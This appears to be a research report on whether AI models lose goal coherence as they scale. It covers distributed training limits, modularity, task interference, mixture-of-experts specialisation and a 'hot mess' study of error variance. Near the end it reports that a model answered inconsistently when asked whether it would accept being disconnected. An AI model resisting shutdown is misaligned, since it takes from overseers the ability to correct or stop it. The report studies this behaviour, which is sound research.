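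Sohl-Dickstein suggested a more direct measure. For each species, researchers would identify a resource that limits its life, such as time or food, and estimate how much of it goes to activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. A species would be less coherent the larger that share was. He recognises that the result would depend on choices such as whether play counts as directly linked to survival. That choice would strongly affect the scores of large-brained animals if they spend more of their lives learning. For example, a young chimpanzee that plays all afternoon would score as incoherent unless researchers counted play as learning that helps it survive.

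On the evidence so far, larger-brained animals do not act less consistently. Their impulse control is often better, and slime moulds, worms, bees, monkeys and people all make inconsistent choices, with no visible trend by brain size. Researchers would have to follow individuals of several related species for years to learn whether larger-brained animals have less stable long-term goals, which is still unknown.

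## Wiring and delay in AI hardware

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so their parts are spread across several chips and have to exchange results over a distance. As in a brain, the links use material and energy, and messages take time to arrive. Unlike a moving animal, however, a chip can usually stop and wait for a late message.

### Splitting one model over many chips

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the list by large tables of numbers called matrices. The entries in these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. In training, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. A calculation then runs backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change to reduce the error, and the weights are updated.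 Each update is called a training step.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of it. One of the four applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which have several alternative versions of part of a layer, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them.

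| Split by | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model | Proposed changes to every weight | Once per training step |
| Matrices | A piece of each matrix | Partial sums | In every layer |
| Layers | A few of the layers | Results for each token | Whenever a token moves to another group's layers |
| Experts | Some of the experts | Results for each token | Whenever a token's next expert is in another group |

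When training is split by data, each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per weight at every step, or 200 billion numbers for a model with 100 billion weights. Splitting by layers moves much less data but can leave chips idle, because later layers can't start until earlier ones finish. If N groups of chips work in sequence on a batch cut into m pieces, each group is idle for a fraction (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m) of the time. With eight groups, that is 88 percent for an undivided batch and 11 percent for one cut into 56 pieces. A newer schedule fills even these gaps with calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

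Large training runs combine these methods, because dividing the work along several dimensions moves less data than dividing it along one. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, spreading the same model and batch over 16 times as many chips still roughly doubles the communication relative to the computation. If link capacity is the bottleneck, the larger cluster works only about eight times as fast.

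When people use a finished model, its weights no longer change, so separate copies don't need to exchange anything. A copy that spans several chips still needs the other kinds of exchange. It writes one token at a time and can't start the next until the previous one has passed through all the layers.

### A wiring rule shared by brains and chips

Inside a single chip, designers face the question that Ringo asked about brains, which is how many connections a growing group of parts needs. In the 1960s an engineer named Rent noticed a pattern in computer circuits. If a block of a circuit contains N components, the number of connections C between the block and everything outside it is roughly

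C = k·N^p,

where k is a constant and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. If p is 0.75, a block with 16 times as many components has eight times as many outside connections, or half as many per component. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a study of the fruit fly, describes the rule as an observed pattern with some scatter, which nobody has derived from theory.

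*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) tested the rule on a small benchmark chip circuit, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and two human brain networks. One human network came from diffusion scans of five people. The other linked regions whose gray matter volumes varied together across 259 people, which is only an indirect sign of a connection. The researchers repeatedly divided each network in half, cutting as few links as possible, and compared the number of parts in each piece with the number of links crossing its boundary. They also rewired each network in two ways, at random and to make its links as short as possible.

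| Network | Rent exponent | Rewired at random | Rewired for short links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit, 440 components | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Worm, 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Human brain, gray matter volumes | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Human brain, diffusion scans | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The four real networks match within the margins of error, which range from 0.04 to 0.07. They are clearly more complex than networks with the shortest possible links. They differ less from randomly wired networks, and for the worm the difference is smaller than the margin of error.

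Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains and chips both use more wire than the minimum, which allows more complex connections. In chips, such connections are associated with greater computing power. Links in the human network from diffusion scans were on average about twice as long as in its shortest version and less than half as long as in its random version. The chip's links were more than six times as long as in its shortest version. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* treats the shared exponent as a case of convergent design, in which the need to limit wire leads very different systems to the same solution.

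Bassett and colleagues also used the human exponents to predict how white matter grows with gray matter across mammals, and their prediction was close to the measured trend. That match is weaker evidence now that Mota and colleagues have found different trends in different groups of mammals. *The fractal brain*, a review, still treats as unresolved whether the rule holds for the mammalian neocortex. The chip evidence is also limited, because the circuit studied had only 440 components, far fewer than a modern GPU, and the study did not cover the links between chips.

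Even so, in any large system that follows Rent's rule with an exponent below 1, a block's outside connections grow more slowly than its contents, so a larger block has to do a larger share of its work internally. AI clusters have a similar structure, with very fast links among a few neighbouring chips and slower ones between groups.

### Delay in seconds and in steps

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, 50 million times as fast as a signal in a thin axon that conducts at 4 metres per second. But delays in AI hardware can be longer relative to the time each computing step takes. A cortical neuron combines its inputs over roughly 10 milliseconds, so a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to arrive is delayed by about one step. Light takes 0.5 microseconds to travel through 100 metres of fibre, and in that time a 2 gigahertz chip completes 1,000 cycles and a faster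 chip completes more.

A cycle is a very small unit of work, though, and a chip seldom needs a message from elsewhere at every cycle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the example of Falcon-180B, a large language model from 2023. During its training, a typical matrix multiplication on one chip involved about 155 billion individual multiplications and took about a millisecond. The table gives delays both in cycles and in matrix multiplications of this length.

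| Length of fibre | One-way delay | Cycles at 2 GHz | Millisecond-long multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 0.5 microseconds | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 83 kilometres | 0.42 milliseconds | 830,000 | 0.42 |
| 1,130 kilometres | 5.6 milliseconds | 11 million | 5.6 |

Real links can come close to these figures. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page from the data storage company WEKA, gives a 0.9-millisecond round trip over an 83-kilometre link. Light alone needs 0.83 milliseconds, so better equipment could save very little. Light takes roughly as long to travel the longest distance in the table, about 700 miles, as the fastest nerve fibres take to carry a signal between the hemispheres of a monkey or an ape.

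Within a building, most of the delay comes from the equipment rather than the distance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a single message over a fast network takes about 1 microsecond, and that an exchange in which eight neighbouring chips add up their partial sums takes about 10. Such delays hardly matter during training, when each matrix multiplication takes a millisecond or more. They can matter when a model writes an answer, because each token requires far less work. If a model has 100 layers and each needs two exchanges of 10 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 2 milliseconds per token, so the model can write no more than 500 tokens a second, however fast its chips are.

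### A forecast of the limits to training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a theoretical model to forecast how large a training run could become before communication limited it. They measured size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications. For a three-month run on H100 chips, they expected efficiency to start falling at about 2×10^28 FLOP. By that point, each chip would do less than 80 percent of the useful work it could do alone. They expected a "latency wall" at about 2×10^31 FLOP, beyond which adding chips would not help.

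The wall exists because some of the work has to happen in sequence. The estimate assumes that each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and that each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including the time for messages. With 100 layers, a training step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, so three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, training uses about 9×10^15 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model should have about one weight for every 20 training tokens, which gives about 430 trillion weights. At six operations per weight and token, the total is roughly 2×10^31 operations.

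The forecast depends heavily on these inputs, because the limit changes with the square of the batch size and of the delay. Cutting every delay to a tenth would raise the limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this was about the most that better hardware could achieve without a radically new technology. Batch size is much less certain. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond some size extra text hardly improves an update, just as extra responses hardly change the result of a large opinion poll. The forecast assumes that this useful size grows slowly as models improve. If it grew as fast as another team had reported, efficiency would not start to fall until about 3×10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called that rather optimistic. Using a wider model with fewer layers would also help, but they found little research on how much quality it would lose.

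The forecast is too optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly over the experts. Cost could also become the limit before delay does, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Clusters in 2026

When the forecast appeared in November 2024, the largest training run was about a hundredth of the size at which efficiency was expected to start falling. At the growth rate of the time, runs would reach that size in about three years. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch projects that several sites will reach about a million by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates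 that by November the computers at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

A million H100s running at full speed for three months would perform about 8×10^27 FLOP at the usual 16-bit precision. That is still below the forecast's threshold, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. Epoch also points out that one site may serve many jobs. The forecast has therefore not been properly tested yet, but Epoch lists planned sites of more than 3.5 million H100 equivalents for late 2027 and early 2028, which would make a test feasible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed fast links within groups of eight chips, but the racks in Microsoft's newest data centres now link 72.

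Companies can also run one job across several sites. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, singled out Google for its skill at training across several data centres. Particle.news' *Microsoft Activates Fairwater AI Superfactory* reports that Microsoft has linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, to run single large jobs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first.

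The volume of data is a greater obstacle than the distance. If each site has its own copy of the model, the copies need to exchange results only once per step, and a few milliseconds of travel add little to a step that lasts a second or more. But sending 200 billion numbers of two bytes each would take 32 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, compared with about a fortieth of a second over the 136-terabit-per-second link that WEKA describes. Developers without such fast links have to reduce the traffic or hide the delay. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines. People had considered this unfeasible, partly because of the links between the machines.

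### Copies that synchronise rarely

Letting the copies train separately for a while can reduce the traffic. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group of chips trains its own copy of a model on its own share of the text. After many steps, the groups average how far each weight has moved. Suppose a weight starts at 10 everywhere and reaches 12 in one copy and 16 in another. The average movement is 4, so the method raises the shared weight by an amount based on that average and on earlier movements, and every copy continues from the new value. With eight groups, the model was as good as one trained with full synchronisation, although the groups communicated 500 times less.

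Later tests on larger models gave similar results. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that at 4 billion and 10 billion weights, DiLoCo produced slightly better models than ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication. Another version of DiLoCo sends the weights in small portions while training continues, so the links never carry the whole model at once.

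All these versions still made every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement. A central program merges the weights of whichever groups have reported, so a group that breaks down doesn't hold up the others. This becomes important in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

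The team simulated failures at this rate while training models on a much smaller number of real chips. Ordinary training, even when able to continue without the failed chips, kept 58 percent of the cluster doing useful work. The decoupled version with eight groups kept 88 percent. For a model with 5 billion weights, ordinary training gave average scores of 69.7 on text tests and 59.4 on image tests, while the decoupled version gave 69.8 and 58.6. These differences are small enough to be noise. But the largest model in the comparison had 9 billion weights, and leading models are far larger.

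### Why a model can wait

A model whose chips wait for each other's results computes nearly the same function on slow links as on fast ones. If one chip's part of a sum is 7 and another's is 5, the first chip keeps its 7 until the 5 arrives, and the total is 12 whether that takes a microsecond or an hour. When an elephant stumbles, by contrast, its leg keeps moving while the signal travels. The model's function is only nearly the same because chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit and occasionally change which of two closely matched words the model chooses.

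AI hardware differs from brains in other ways that weaken the comparison. The skull and the birth canal limit the size of a brain, whereas a data centre's owner can add another building or site if there is enough power. Weights can also be copied exactly. In the decoupled system, a group that has been out of action for a long time copies another group's current state and continues from there, while no animal can replace what one hemisphere has learned with what the other has learned. Ordinary training goes further and makes all copies identical again after every step. Chips spend time waiting as a result, and that time grows with every additional chip that might be slow or broken.

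Hardware delay therefore limits how fast a model can run and how large a model developers can train in a reasonable time. In a synchronised model, longer delays give no reason to expect that its parts will start to work against each other or that its goals will become less stable. Delay could still affect behaviour indirectly. If communication becomes the bottleneck, developers may choose wider models with fewer layers, which might behave differently. Delay also matters when a model has to respond in real time, such as when it steers a robot or works alongside other AI agents, because a correct answer may arrive too late to be useful.

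Not waiting for messages is the exception, because it changes the calculation itself. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this with eight groups of chips from two hardware generations, which ran at different speeds. They trained a model with 2 billion weights under three rules for when to merge.

| Rule for merging | Chips doing useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
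| Merge as soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one reports and a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without any wait, most merges used the work of a single group, and the image score fell by almost a third. The program also merged much more often under this rule, which may have caused some of the drop. The short wait restored almost all the lost quality and added no working time, because the chips were already busy with their next steps during it. Not all late information did harm, since groups in the tests with simulated failures repeatedly came back with outdated weights and the scores hardly changed. The scores measure skill, so they do not show whether the model's goals became less consistent.

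## Shared circuits, interference and modules in artificial networks

Developers can spread a model over many chips without dividing its computation, but the computation may still have separate parts. As in a brain, the units of an artificial network can form modules. Modularity reduces the number of connections and keeps tasks that use different units from interfering with each other.

Saving connections matters more to a brain than to most AI models. A brain needs more material and energy for longer axons, but a connection in a model is a number in memory, and it generally takes the same memory and computation whichever two units it joins. Interference between tasks doesn't require physical wires, so it can arise in both brains and models.

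### Modules that save connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether penalising connections is enough to produce modules. They simulated the evolution of small networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained an object. Over 25,000 generations, networks that did well left more offspring, with random mutations. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a low total connection penalty, which rose with the length of the connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

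The researchers measured modularity with a score called Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one link, six of the seven links (86 percent) lie inside a triangle, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so Q is 0.36.

| Result | Selected for accuracy only | Selected for accuracy and low connection cost |
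|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modular networks adapted quickly because the new question used the same two sub-answers, so the final step was almost all that had to change. Without a connection cost, modules did not evolve, because many non-modular networks also answer perfectly and selection for accuracy alone does not favor modular ones. The task suited modules because its two halves were independent, but the connection cost also raised modularity, though to a lower level, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*,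 found that connection costs also lead networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) applied a similar penalty to a network that learns instead of evolving. According to the University of Cambridge, they gave each unit a position in a virtual space, made distant units harder to connect, and trained the network to find the shortest route through a simple maze. The network developed hubs, as brains do, but the same unit could respond to several locations in the maze, so economical wiring did not produce single-purpose units.

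Later experiments support the link between wiring cost and modularity but complicate it. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising as the researchers penalized distance more heavily. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), networks that evolved to forecast chaotic systems shed costly connections, but only within the range of modularity that allowed accurate forecasts. The task therefore limited how modular they could become.

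A connection cost can also make a network more like a brain without making it better at its task than an ordinary network. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, trained three kinds of network on a memory task where guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Ordinary networks reached 92 percent accuracy in about 4,000 rounds of training. Networks that could receive information only through "visual" units and answer only through "association" units reached 74 percent in about 21,000 rounds. Adding the distances between real brain regions to these restrictions cut training to about 12,000 rounds, and accuracy was 76 percent. Only the networks with both the restrictions and the distances predicted human brain activity better than chance.

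*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) suggests that a layout that is efficient under a wiring budget would only restrict a model that has no such budget. Researchers can still impose a brain-like layout on a language model, as *Topoformer* (2025) and *TopoNets* (2025) do. But ordinary training of large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular, according to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025). If large AI models have modules, saving wiring is probably not the reason.

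### When two tasks collide

People can learn fairly easily to repeat words they hear while typing out a text they see. Reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, attribute the difference to the parts of the brain that each pair of tasks shares. Repeating speech uses hearing and the voice, while copying text uses sight and the hands. Reading aloud and taking dictation both need the brain's representations of how words sound and are spelled, but for different words at the same time.

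Two tasks can interfere with each other even if they have different inputs and outputs. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, and a person has to say the colour of the ink while pressing a button that stands for the word. One task runs from colour to speech and the other from word to hand. But people can also read aloud, so a third pathway, from word to speech, can interfere with naming the colour.

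Suppose the colour pushes speech towards "red" with a strength of 2, and the word pushes it towards "green" with a strength of 3, because reading is the stronger habit. If the person only has to name the colour, they can reduce the word's push to 1 and correctly say "red". But the button task needs the word at full strength, so if they do both tasks at once, they wrongly say "green". With enough practice, they might develop separate units for the button task, but they would then have to learn again something about words that the shared units already contain.

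### How many tasks a larger network can do at once

Feng and colleagues tested whether larger networks can do many more tasks at the same time. They simulated networks with 10 to 1,000 pathways, each of which performed one task. Each input also fed a fifth of the outputs, and three-quarters of these extra links pushed towards the wrong answer. They then searched for the number of active pathways that gave the best overall performance.

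The best number of tasks was seven with 10 pathways, 17 with 100, and 20 or 23 with 1,000 (the paper gives both figures). In a second version, in which each pathway gathered evidence over time before responding, even 1,000 pathways supported fewer than 14 tasks. The researchers considered an overlap of one-fifth realistic because two datasets on the macaque cortex gave 15 and 23 percent. Those figures measure links between whole cortical areas, so they are only a rough guide to how much two tasks overlap.

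Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, proved a related limit. Their network has n inputs and n outputs, and every input and output has d connections. Each connection is a task. Two tasks interfere if they share an input or an output, or if a third connection joins the input of one to the output of the other, as reading aloud does in the colour example. In any such network, there is a set of n tasks that share no inputs or outputs, yet of which no more than

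9n/√d

can run together. With 8,100 connections at each input and output, the limit is a tenth of the tasks, and four times as many connections would halve it.

The effect of size depends on whether d grows with the network. If d stays the same, the limit rises in proportion to n. If every input always connects to a fifth of the outputs, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the limit rises only with the square root of n, so a network 100 times as large could have a limit only ten times as high.

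This is a worst case, for the set of tasks that fits together least well. Alon and colleagues also designed networks that can always run at least half of any sufficiently small set of tasks. *Multitasking Capacity* (2018) improves on these designs but shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can calculate the capacity of an arbitrary network.

Petri, Musslick and colleagues, in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, analysed the more typical case in which circumstances determine which tasks come up. Suppose any two tasks have a one in five chance of interfering. A group of m tasks contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that none of them interfere is about

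0.8^(m(m−1)/2).

The chance that a given set of tasks can all be done at once without interference is 80 percent for two tasks, 51 percent for three, 11 percent for five and about one in 23,000 for ten. Under this formula, the chance does not depend on the size of the network. Doubling the network's size still roughly doubles the largest number of tasks it can do at once, but an animal can rarely choose which tasks it needs to combine.

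These results assume that overlap grows as fast as size. In larger brains, each neuron reaches a smaller share of the others, which could reduce the overlap and allow more tasks. Low connectedness would then have an advantage besides saving wire. But the share of neurons each neuron reaches is not the same as the share of tasks that interfere, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Why networks share, and who goes first

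Sharing units makes it harder to do several tasks at once but easier to learn them. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) points out that people often confuse these two abilities. A child who has learned how words sound by listening can use that knowledge to speak, read aloud and sing. If each task had its own separate units, the child would have to learn the sounds again for each one.

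*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* compares how much reward an ideal learner would earn using shared or separate representations for a set of tasks. Under a wide range of conditions, sharing earns more because it speeds up learning, even though the learner loses some ability to multitask.

A network that shares units between tasks then needs a way to decide which task goes first. Feng and colleagues compare such a network to a railway, where more direct lines between towns mean more crossings, so the signals have to hold some trains back. In their account, people can do only a few demanding tasks at once because the tasks overlap, and control manages this overlap rather than causing the limit. Taking turns still takes time, so it is a control cost in the sense defined at the start.

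Running several copies of an AI model can avoid some of this interference. If a company wants a language model to translate a letter and check a spreadsheet at the same time, it can run two copies, which no animal can do with its brain. Copies help less when a single answer has to meet several requirements, such as following an unusual format while reasoning about a difficult problem, because the same units may have to serve both.

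### How mixture-of-experts models divide their work

Mixture-of-experts models are designed to keep some of their units apart, in groups called experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, using weights based on those scores.

Such a model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Many model names give both numbers, rounded, so Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The table shows the three Qwen models from 2025 and 2026 that *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines, and a Gemma model that appears in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts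 for Efficient Adaptation* (2026).

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9% |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 2026 | 26 billion | 4 billion | 15% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them, about 6 percent, for each token. The share of all its parameters used for each token is higher because the parts of the model outside the experts process every token.

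### Separate parts without separate jobs

Separating a network's units into modules does not guarantee that the modules will do different things, such as one expert handling law and another biology. Béna and Goodman (2025) showed this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built networks with two modules of 25 units and showed each module a different handwritten digit. Each module had to identify its own digit, and otherwise needed to know only whether the two digits were both odd, both even or one of each. In principle, the modules could do this by exchanging a single yes-or-no signal.

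The modules still specialised only weakly unless they were almost cut off from each other. With two modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.4 when only a ninth of the possible connections between the modules are present, but specialisation was weak even above that level. Small modules and unrelated digits also encouraged specialisation. These networks were tiny, but they show that connections can be a poor guide to function. Conversely, in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), groups of units took on distinct functions earlier in training than they developed distinct connections.

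*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three mixture-of-experts language models each used mostly the same experts for law, mathematics and biology, a group it calls a "standing committee". Wang and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test into nine fields and listed the experts each model used most in each field. They scored the similarity of two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. The average was about 0.87 in every model. For comparison, two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 7/9, or 0.78.

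But they mainly recorded which experts the router preferred at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may be much the same whatever the subject, which would make the lists look more alike. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) studied ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and reported that experts for particular fields do exist.

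Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, propose that experts specialise in narrower tasks. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. This task is more specific than "mathematics" but involves more than recognising one symbol.

Zhou and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by looking at the individual units, or neurons, inside the experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to texts in each field. Two samples from the same field shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. The neurons for one field were spread over experts that also served other fields, but unevenly. On average, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important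 to one field alone. An expert can therefore serve many fields while some of its neurons specialise in one.

### Interference between features

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Because of the overlap, two concepts that appear together can interfere with each other, much as tasks do, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

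Herbst and colleagues tested whether routing reduces this overlap. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, from the activity of one to 64 neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The effect was stronger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. Neurons in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, were less distinct than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6 percent.

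Part of this advantage may come from the method. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with many experts had more chances to produce a good match. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already filtered out some of the confusing cases. In one comparison, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters had more distinct neurons than a related dense model with 7 billion, so model size is an unlikely explanation.

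### Whether modules threaten goal coherence

None of these experiments measured goals, so they can show only how modules might affect goals. Specialisation is compatible with a single goal. A hospital's surgeons and pharmacists have different knowledge and routines, but both work to make the patient well. Similarly, an expert that closes brackets is equally useful whatever text the model is producing.

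Experts also cannot act separately, because the layer adds up their outputs and the whole model then produces one token at a time. If the outputs of two experts make different continuations more likely, the result may be a poor compromise, but the model will not carry out two actions at once.

Habits tied to a context are a more plausible threat to goal coherence. Suppose a developer trains a model to express uncertainty, but uses only medical questions. If the habit depends on neurons that the model also uses for programming, it may carry over to questions about code. If it depends mostly on neurons used for medicine, the model may express uncertainty about a diagnosis but still give overconfident answers about a bug. Each part works as trained and the parts don't interfere with each other, but the model's behaviour as a whole does not fit one stable set of goals.

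Tasks that share units would interfere with each other when a network performs them at the same time, but sharing would also make behaviour more consistent, because what the network learns in one setting can affect what it does in others. Separate units prevent this interference and let a network change one part without disturbing the rest, as the networks with a connection cost did when their question changed. That independence could also let the parts become inconsistent with each other.

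Zhou and colleagues found that language models have some of the separation this would require. Even on the same kind of material, the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free writing had only 35 percent in common, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format. But the researchers chose these neurons by how much they contributed to processing text, not by whether they influenced the model's goals. Different neurons for medicine and programming may only hold different facts.

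They also traced how this organisation develops in three families of models. During pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing, with typical correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between one saved version and the next. During post-training, when developers shape how the model responds to people, the correlations were 0.997 to 0.998. Post-training may therefore adjust behaviour largely within existing divisions. Or it may change the weights less between saved versions, and even a small weight change can have a large effect on behaviour.

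A more direct test would be to teach several models the same habit in one subject and measure how far it spreads to other subjects. If separate modules threaten goal coherence, the habit should spread least in the models with the fewest important neurons shared between subjects.

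## Goal coherence in single AI models as they grow

Researchers can check how consistently an AI model behaves by giving it the same task many times, asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, or training a habit in one setting and looking for it in others. Hägele and colleagues used the first method to test whether more capable models become a "hot mess", measuring how much a model's failures vary between attempts.

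### Bias and variance

A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is consistently wrong. A clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half is wrong by just as much, but its errors average out to zero. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the variable part variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + variance.

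Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Both clocks have a total error of 100, but variance accounts for none of the first clock's error and all of the second's, so their error-incoherence is 0 percent and 100 percent respectively.

The measure describes what a model's errors are like and ignores how large they are. Consider two imaginary models:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
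|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

Model B has less bias and less variance than model A, and a quarter of A's total error, but its incoherence score is much higher.

Computer code is a simple case because it either passes a test or fails it. Suppose a model writes the same program many times and fails one test in 30 percent of its attempts. Its error on that test is 0.30. The bias² is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, which is also the chance that two separate attempts both fail, and the variance is the remaining 0.21. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.30, or 70 percent, the same as the pass rate. On any single test, a model that passes more often has higher error-incoherence. Across many tests, the result depends on how the failures are spread. A model that fails each of ten tests a tenth of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 percent, while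 one that always fails the same test and passes the other nine has an error-incoherence of zero.

### The tasks and models

Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a definite target, since bias has no meaning without one.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers difficult multiple-choice science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | The correct option |
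| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 reported problems in real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-written safety questions | Says, for example, whether it would accept being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |
| Toy optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and ran each prompt three times. They tested three leading models of summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini). To study the effect of model size, they used the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated bias and variance from the probabilities a model gave to each option. Other versions of the bias and variance formula produced similar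 patterns.

The safety questions produced some of the most variable answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They picked this question because its answers were among the most variable in the set.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long each model reasoned about them and found this rise in every setting. On the coding tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions.

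Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Coding attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

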